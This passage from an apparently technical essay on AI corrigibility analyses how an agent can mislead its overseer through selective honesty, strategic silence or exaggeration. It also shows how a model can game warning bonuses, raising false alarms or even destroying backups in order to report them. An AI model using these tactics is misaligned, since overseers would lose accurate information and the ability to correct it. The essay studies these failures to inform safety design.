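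The agent can do better still by being selectively honest. Suppose it says "go" for every safe task and half of the harmful ones, and "stop" for the rest. It says "go" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the chance of harm is then 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The overseer expects

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-10) = 0$$

from letting the task run. This is no worse than shutdown, so vigilance doesn't require a press. The agent expects 7.5, while the overseer's expected utility falls from 2.5 with an honest alarm to 0, which is what they would get by stopping everything.

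The same calculation for other probabilities of harm gives:

| Probability of harm | Tasks run, silence | Tasks run, honest alarm | Tasks run, agent's best policy | Overseer, honest alarm | Overseer, agent's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 30% | 1 | 0 |

This is an instance of a problem that *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses in economics. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, while the judge wants the correct verdict. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone when there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% when the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates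 every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to her initial belief. She is certain of innocence 40% of the time and puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 the other 60%, so her average belief in guilt is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as her initial belief. In the warning example, the overseer hears "go" 75% of the time and then puts the chance of harm at 1/3. The overseer hears "stop" the other 25% of the time and is then certain of harm. The average is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which is again the initial belief.

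Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best policy by plotting its payoff against the receiver's belief. The neutral agent gets 10 if the overseer puts the chance of harm at 1/3 or less, and 0 otherwise. The agent's highest achievable expected payoff is the smallest concave function that never falls below this graph. This function equals 10 up to a probability of 1/3 and $15(1-q)$ for any higher probability $q$. If the overseer starts at 0.2, they already do what the agent wants, so the agent gains nothing by informing them. If they start at 0.5, the agent can expect 7.5 from selective honesty.

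Selective honesty requires a randomised signal, because the agent must treat some harmful tasks differently from others. Carey and Everitt consider only policies in which the agent's observations determine its decisions. If the agent observes only whether the task is safe or harmful, it can't say "go" for half of the harmful ones, and its best option is to report honestly. But if it also observes an irrelevant detail, such as whether the job number is odd or even, it can use that detail as a coin toss.

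The agent must also stick to its policy. Once it finds that a task is harmful, it would rather say "go" every time, but an overseer who expected this would ignore the message and press. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. In constrained optimisation, the vigilance constraint has a similar effect. If the overseer trusts every "go", a policy that says it for more than half of the harmful tasks leaves them non-vigilant, so the algorithm rejects it. The agent's best policy misleads the overseer as often as the constraint allows.

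### Evidence and scepticism

An overseer can do better if the agent's evidence is verifiable. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

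To see why, suppose a product is equally likely to have any quality from 1 to 5, and buyers treat a silent seller's product as average. Sellers with a 4 or 5 gain by proving it. The average among silent sellers then falls from 3 to 2, so sellers with a 3 gain by proving it too, and eventually only those with a 1 have no reason to speak.

This process doesn't necessarily start in the original warning example, where the probability of harm is 0.2. Milgrom's salesman sells more whenever buyers think better of the product, but the agent only needs the overseer not to press. Suppose the agent already knows whether the task is safe and can show the real state of the backups at a loss of 0.01. If the overseer lets silent agents run, even an agent with a safe task prefers silence, because it gets 10 by staying silent and 9.99 by showing the backups. If the overseer presses after silence, an agent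 with a safe task shows the backups and gets 9.99 instead of 0. Silence then indicates harm, so the overseer is right to press.

Both patterns are self-consistent and satisfy vigilance, but the overseer expects about 4 from the sceptical one and 2 from the trusting one. The sceptical rule also changes the agent's incentive before it knows whether the task is safe. Silence is then worth 0 to the agent, and arranging to show the backups is worth nearly 8. An agent that knows the task is harmful still has no reason to report it, but the overseer will stop the task anyway.

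Scepticism is less useful if the overseer isn't sure that the agent knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. In the warning example, suppose the agent checks the backups with probability $k$ and always shows them if they are safe. The chance of harm after silence is

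$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8(1-k)}.$$

This is above 1/3 only if $k$ is above 1/2. If the agent checks less often than that, the overseer does better by not intervening when the agent is silent, and an agent that has found a problem can stay silent because the overseer can't distinguish it from one that never checked.

Scepticism also does not make the agent run a better test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results still hold if the sender can conceal the test's outcome, as long as its messages are verifiable and the receiver knows which test it chose. When the probability of harm is 0.5, the agent could openly install an alarm that misses half of the harmful transfers and hand over its complete log. The overseer would see everything the agent had learned from the alarm, but its expected payoff would still be only 0.

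### Vigilance without the overseer's utility function

Carey and Everitt acknowledge a more basic difficulty with constrained optimisation. Vigilance and caution are defined by the overseer's true utility function, so designers would need that function to apply the constraints. If they had it, they could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. But corrigibility is supposed to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong.

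An error in the function can make the vigilance constraint useless. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.5 and the designers value a harmful task at −5 instead of −10. By their figures, letting every task run is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0, so the agent may say "go" every time. An overseer who trusts the agent loses 2.5 on average.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by limiting how often the agent says "go". Once they have chosen the limit, they need no utility function to enforce it. Under a 75% limit, the neutral agent's policy would be worth 0 to the overseer if the agent still let every safe transfer through. But the hasty agent, which gets 20 for a harmful transfer and 10 for a safe one, could say "go" to every harmful transfer and half of the safe ones. This also adds up to 75%, but the overseer's expected payoff falls to 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.75.

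Besides indifference methods, Carey and Everitt suggest several partial substitutes that don't require full knowledge of the overseer's values:

- AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan. This might expose the threat to the backups if one of the advisers knew about it and gained by raising it.
- Interpretability tools, which examine an AI system's internal workings, could detect lies. An agent that stays silent tells none, so the tools would have to look for what it knows and hasn't mentioned.
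- Designers could train the agent to describe the consequences of its plans. This comes closest to rewarding a warning, though its effect depends on how they score the descriptions.

To make agents more cautious, they suggest training methods that favour small or reversible effects. Such a method might lead the database agent to copy the backups before overwriting them, which would prevent the harm even without a warning.

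They add that existing methods may not be enough because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1. In his thesis, Carey notes that we still lack a theory of how to give an AI system an incentive to provide all the information the overseer needs to stay vigilant. In the original warning example, though, the overseer is vigilant without any information from the agent, so a theory that aimed only at vigilance would still allow the agent to provide none.

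## Adding a term that rewards truthful or informative reports

Designers could give the agent a direct incentive to report truthfully, instead of relying on the overseer's vigilance. They could subtract utility when the agent deceives the overseer, or add utility when it tells the overseer the truth. Whether this works depends largely on what the agent could still gain from the overseer's ignorance.

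### The objection to penalties

Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception by considering an agent that maximises a utility function $U$ but believes its programmers meant it to maximise another, $U^*$. If the programmers notice the mistake, they may replace $U$. The agent counts that as a loss, so it gains by making them think $U$ and $U^*$ are the same. A penalty for deception doesn't remove this gain, so the agent searches for a way around the penalty.

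They consider the search itself a design error, even if everyone expects it to fail, because the agent would harm its designers if the search succeeded. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

A bonus for warnings is open to the same objection, though they don't discuss one. Suppose an uncorrected neutral agent, which gets 10 for any finished task and 0 for a stopped one, also gets a bonus $L$ for each true warning. Before it knows whether the task is harmful, it expects 10 from silence and $8 + 0.2L$ from an alarm that the overseer will hear. A bonus above 10 makes the alarm better than silence. But the agent could instead have the alarm print its warning in a log that nobody reads, which is worth $10 + 0.2L$, or 2 more than the audible alarm however large the bonus is.

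The objection is much weaker if the agent does not benefit from the overseer's ignorance. Under causal indifference, the neutral agent expects $10 + 0.2L$ from either warning, so it gains nothing by hiding one, and the bonus only has to cover the effort of reporting.

Potham and Harms (2025) go further in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, proposing that an AI system's overriding objective should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. An agent with only this objective would have no rival goal to protect by deceiving them. But it would still seek whatever scored best on the designers' definition of empowerment, so an error in that definition could cause similar problems.

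### Nayebi's five ranked terms

Aran Nayebi leaves a possibly flawed task goal in place but ranks it below the safety goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the agent has the same moves as in the off-switch game and can also send messages. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. *Deference* ($U_1$) is +1 if the agent waits, and −1 if it runs the task without asking or switches itself off.
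2. *Switch access* ($U_2$) is minus the change in how likely the agent thinks it is that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness* ($U_3$) is +1 if every message the agent sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* ($U_4$) is minus the average change in the agent's expectations for a set of auxiliary measures, such as whether anyone can still shut it down.
5. *Task utility* ($U_5$) measures success at the task and lies between $-B$ and $B$.

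The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease down the list, and they must also satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The second condition ensures that the agent never does better by lying. Replacing a lie with the truth gains it $2\alpha_3$, and at worst loses it $\alpha_4$ on impact and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task. The first condition likewise ensures that the agent never does better by failing to defer. The third ensures that avoiding even the smallest nonzero impact penalty, $|c_{min}|$, outweighs any possible gain on the task.

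Theorem 1 states that under these conditions, an optimal agent always waits for the overseer, leaves the switch working, says nothing false and minimizes its impact. It pursues the task only within those limits.

### Silence counts as truthful

An agent that sends no messages has sent no false ones, so it also gets +1 for truthfulness. Nayebi's proof relies on this. To show that a lying policy isn't optimal, he replaces each lie with either a true statement or an empty message.

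The truthfulness term therefore can't favour a warning over silence. The deference term can't either, because the agent waits for the overseer in both cases, but it does rule out the quiet fix, because the agent loses by switching itself off. If the second and fourth terms are 0, the choice between a warning and silence depends only on the task utility.

The warning example shows how this works, though the figures are an inference from Nayebi's definitions. Suppose $B$ is 10 and the impact penalty is always 0 or 1. Weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy all the conditions. The table gives the total score of an agent that knows the task is harmful, with the second and fourth terms at 0 and no cost for reporting:

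| Agent's move | Task utility matches the overseer's values | Task utility is 10 for any finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and warn | 65 | 65 |
| Wait in silence | 55 | 75 |
| Wait and claim the backups are safe | 11 | 31 |
| Switch itself off | −21 | −21 |
| Run the task without asking | −31 | −11 |

An agent whose task utility matches the overseer's values gains 10 by warning the overseer. An agent with the flawed task utility loses 10 by doing so, as it would without any correction. The ranking prevents the agent from lying, but whether it gives the warning still depends on the task utility, which is the term designers have most reason to distrust.

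Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information. He responds by using the low-impact term to stop the agent from taking irreversible actions that the overseer hasn't explicitly approved. In the warning example, however, the uninformed overseer does approve the transfer.

For current language models, he suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. These tests score the answers a model gives, so they wouldn't detect its failure to send a warning.

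### Whether the impact terms favour a warning

The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it blocks them depends on the auxiliary measures, which Nayebi leaves largely to the designers. The following cases are again inferences from his definitions, using the same weights.

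If the only auxiliary measure is whether the backups exist, silence is penalized when the transfer destroys them. The agent with the flawed task utility then scores 75 − 21 = 54 for silence and 65 for a warning, so the term makes it warn the overseer, as Nayebi intends.

If the measure is instead whether the old database is still online, every finished transfer incurs the penalty, even a safe one. An agent that shares the overseer's values scores 49 if a safe transfer goes ahead and 65 if the overseer stops it. The agent therefore has a reason to mention true but alarming facts, such as an unrelated failure last month, in the hope that the overseer will stop the transfer. An agent with a broad set of measures might well notice the threat to the backups, but it would also have more reasons to discourage harmless tasks.

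Nayebi also includes a measure related to shutdown. His description in the workshop version implies a penalty whenever the agent changes the probability of a press. A warning would then lose 21 points and score 44, while silence would score 55, so even an agent with the right task utility would say nothing. The formula avoids this problem because it measures only whether shutdown is *possible*, which a warning doesn't change.

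A further problem is that learning from the overseer's reply can count as impact, because the low-impact term compares the agent's beliefs before and after the reply. In the example where the agent gives a 30% chance that the backups are obsolete, suppose one auxiliary measure is whether the company still needs them. If the agent reports the threat, it learns the answer from the overseer's decision. Its probability that the company needs the backups then moves from 0.7 to either 1 or 0, an average change of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it stays silent, the overseer approves either way and the agent learns nothing.

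If this is the only measure, the smallest penalty is 0.3, so $\alpha_4$ must be above $20/0.3$, or about 67. By reporting, the agent then loses at least 28 points on impact and gains only about 7 on the task. Read literally, the formula discourages the agent from reporting whenever the overseer would respond with useful information.

The switch-access term makes no difference in the warning example, because the switch works whether the overseer allows the transfer or stops it. The 2025 version's definition counts every switch as working. The workshop version corrects this, but its formula counts improvements as changes, so a report that led the overseer to repair a broken switch within the same step would lower the agent's score, unless the overseer would have repaired it anyway.

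### What the guarantees leave out

Nayebi also proves that the design tolerates some error in learning the terms and in planning. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 2.3%. Failure here means that the agent runs the task without approval, switches itself off, lies, or incurs an impact penalty. Omitting a warning counts as failure only if it incurs an impact penalty.

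The version for repeated rounds uses the same list of failures in each round. It adds a "control meter" that tracks gradual loss of human control, but the meter rises only with the risk that designers assign to each action, so leaving something out of a message doesn't in itself raise it.

A separate result, Proposition 3, carries over Carey and Everitt's guarantee that the overseer's expected utility is at least 0, under their assumptions of vigilance and caution. The silent agent in the warning example therefore satisfies this guarantee too. Nayebi also gives a case in which the overseer approves everything. The agent meets the corrigibility criteria for a single round, but every task leaves the overseer worse off than shutdown would. The guarantee therefore depends on the overseer's judgement, and the truthfulness term does not ensure that the overseer has the information to exercise it.

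Designers could redefine truthfulness so that the agent gets +1 only if its messages are true and include every fact that would change the overseer's decision. Silence about a known harm would then score 43 − 22 + 10 = 31 under the flawed task utility, against 65 for a warning. But the agent could apply this rule only with an accurate model of how the overseer decides. If the rule instead required the agent to report everything it had observed, the agent could satisfy it by sending a complete log several thousand pages long.

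### Where to put a bonus for warnings

A bonus for each true warning is simpler, but its effect depends on where designers add it. In the database example, the neutral agent gets a utility of 10 for finishing a harmful transfer, the careful agent gets 4, and the hasty agent gets 20. All three get 10 for finishing a safe one. Suppose each agent decides in advance whether to install an alarm, the alarm lowers its utility by 0.01, and the overseer always presses the button when the alarm sounds. The results below follow from the definitions of the two indifference methods.

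Under utility indifference, the agent never counts a bonus in $U_N$, because it considers only the cases without a press, and the alarm never sounds in those. A bonus in $U_S$ raises the utility the agent expects after a press, but the correction subtracts the same amount. With either placement, the neutral agent expects 9.99 from the alarm, however large the bonus, and 10 from silence.

Designers can avoid this by adding the bonus to the corrected utility as a separate term. The neutral agent then expects $9.99 + 0.2L$ from the alarm, so any bonus above 0.05 is enough. The hasty agent expects the same from the alarm but 12 from silence, so it needs a bonus above 10.05, of which 0.05 covers the alarm itself.

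Under causal indifference, the bonus can be part of $U_N$. The agent evaluates its plan as though the task will go ahead whatever the overseer hears, so it still counts the one task in five where the alarm sounds. The alarm adds $0.2L - 0.01$ for all three agents.

| Design | Neutral | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.05 | 4.05 | 20.05 |
| Utility indifference, bonus in $U_N$ or $U_S$ | No bonus is enough | No bonus needed | No bonus is enough |
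| Utility indifference, bonus added separately | 0.05 | No bonus needed | 10.05 |
| Causal indifference, bonus in $U_N$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The table shows the threshold the bonus must exceed for each agent to install the alarm. Causal indifference does best because it removes the hasty agent's stake in keeping the overseer uninformed. However, the figure of 0.05 assumes that the overseer can respond only by pressing the button. If there is a 5% chance that they would cut the power after a failed press, the neutral agent needs a bonus above 0.55.

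The requirements change if the overseer sometimes misses an alarm. At a 1% miss rate, a bonus in $U_N$ starts to count under utility indifference, but the neutral agent needs a bonus above 4 because it counts the bonus so rarely. If the agent already knows the task is harmful, every case without a press is one in which the overseer missed or ignored its warning. The agent then counts the bonus in full, and a bonus above 0.01 is enough for all three agents.

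Designers also have to end the bonus once the overseer presses the button. Otherwise the agent could get more reward by ignoring the order and continuing to report faults.

### Getting paid for faults

A bonus for warnings gives the agent an incentive to make faults more likely. If the probability of harm is $p$, an agent with an alarm expects $pL$ in bonuses. At $L = 0.1$, a neutral agent that raised $p$ from 0.2 to 0.3 by skipping its usual preparations would gain 0.01. It would gain 0.08 if it deliberately destroyed the backups and then reported it.

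The careful agent's concern for the backups prevents this under causal indifference, but not always under utility indifference. With the alarm in place, the overseer stops any additional harmful transfers, and the correction gives the careful agent 10 for each, as if it had finished a safe one. The careful agent therefore also gains 0.01 by raising the probability to 0.3. Even a small bonus for warnings can lead an agent to cause harm, as a large payoff for shutdown can.

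A small reward can also lead an indifferent agent to raise false alarms. Suppose the overseer investigates each warning but wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones. At $L = 0.1$, a false alarm earns 0.02 on average and uses up 0.01, so the agent reports safe tasks as harmful. A penalty above 0.0125 for each detected false alarm would prevent this.

Designers could instead give the same reward for any correct report, whether the task is harmful or safe, so that the agent no longer gains from faults themselves. But the agent could earn this reward 80% of the time by calling every task safe without checking, so designers must also penalize wrong reports. Even then, an agent that can destroy the backups more easily than check them has a reason to destroy them, because it can then be certain that its report is correct.

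### Paying for what the overseer knows

An agent can earn a bonus for true warnings by hiding them where nobody will read them. Designers could prevent this by paying for what the overseer ends up believing. For example, let $q$ be the probability that the overseer gives to harm, let $x$ be 1 if the task is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and pay the agent

$$K\,\big(1-(q-x)^2\big)$$

as a separate term. An uninformed overseer has $q = 0.2$. If the agent knows the task is harmful, it gets $0.36K$ by staying silent and $K$ if the overseer believes its report, so it gains $0.64K$. Reporting that a task is safe gains it $0.04K$, and installing a reliable alarm in advance gains it $0.16K$. A successful lie earns nothing. For a neutral agent with either indifference correction, a $K$ above 0.0625 is enough to make it install the alarm.

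Problems appear when there is more than one fact to report. If the agent is rewarded separately for each fact, it gains $0.25K$ by settling any question to which the overseer gives even odds, however trivial. At $K = 0.1$, the agent gains 0.025 and loses 0.01 with each such report, so it floods the overseer with them.

An agent limited to one report won't necessarily choose the most important fact, because it gains most by correcting whatever the overseer is most wrong about. If the overseer gives only a 10% probability to a trivial fact about file names, correcting that earns the agent $0.81K$, more than warning about the backups would. Designers could weight each fact by how much it would improve the overseer's decision, but, like the vigilance constraint, this requires the overseer's utility function.

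The reward also depends only on the accuracy of the overseer's belief, not on how the agent produced it. The agent receives the same reward whether it presents clear evidence or applies psychological pressure, if both leave the overseer certain of the same truth.

### Paying for what the overseer can do

Another approach is to reward the agent for the overseer's ability to achieve their goals, without specifying what those goals are. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective of this kind and cautiously suggest that it might be safer than objectives based directly on utility. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from a set of axioms. They define a person's power in a state $s$ as

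$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^\zeta,$$

where $C^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can choose among $k$ goals and be sure of achieving any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The agent doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a model of how they would act for each one.

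They argue that this objective would give an agent an incentive to communicate well, follow orders and accept correction. They support this with theory and stylised situations, and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

The warning example supports the claim if the overseer treats the transfer as routine and stops it only when warned. This calculation, which is not from the paper, covers only two goals, ending the day with the backups intact and ending it with the transfer finished. The agent knows that the transfer will destroy the backups. If the agent says nothing, the overseer can achieve only the second goal, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If the agent warns them, the overseer can achieve either goal, which gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Disabling the button would bring the overseer's power back to 0, so the agent has a reason both to preserve the button and to tell the overseer when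 to use it.

The agent maximises power only *softly*, meaning it favours better options but does not always choose the best. If every other exponent in the objective is 1, it chooses the warning $2^\beta$ times as often as silence, where $\beta$ measures how strongly it favours power. At $\beta = 5$, it would still leave roughly one such harm in 33 unreported.

This result depends heavily on the model of the overseer's behaviour. If the model predicts that an overseer who cares about the backups would stop the transfer as a precaution, the agent sees no value in giving a warning, because the overseer can already achieve both goals without one. If that prediction is wrong, the overseer loses the backups.

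The objective discourages flooding if the model includes the time people spend reading. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the probabilities $C^g$ by 0.99. A trivial report that takes one step to read then lowers the overseer's power by about 0.03 bits, so the agent has a reason to leave it out. The warning about the backups is still worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 35 steps to read.

Selective emphasis remains a problem because every goal counts equally. If the overseer has time for only one report, the agent prefers to report a fact that makes three minor goals achievable rather than the warning, which makes only one achievable, even if the overseer cares only about the backups.

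The agent can also gain by exaggerating, because the measure has no term for truth. Suppose an overseer who wants to keep the backups responds to a plain warning only half the time, but always responds to a claim that the company is about to lose everything. With $\zeta = 2$, the plain warning gives the overseer $\log_2(0.25 + 1)$, or about 0.32 bits, while the exaggeration gives 1 bit. The measure also doesn't discourage the agent from persuading the overseer to stop caring about the backups, because it counts all possible goals regardless of which one the overseer has.

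When an agent's actions affect several people, the objective can even favour withholding a warning. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

which gives more weight to the least powerful people. Suppose a warning would raise the overseer's power from 2 bits to 3 but lead them to stop a transfer that a user relies on, lowering the user's power from 1 bit to 0. With $\xi = 1$, total power is about 0.42 if the agent stays silent and −0.17 if it gives the warning, so the agent has a reason to keep the overseer uninformed. An agent built to empower only designated people, as Potham and Harms propose, would not have this reason if the overseer were designated and the user were not.
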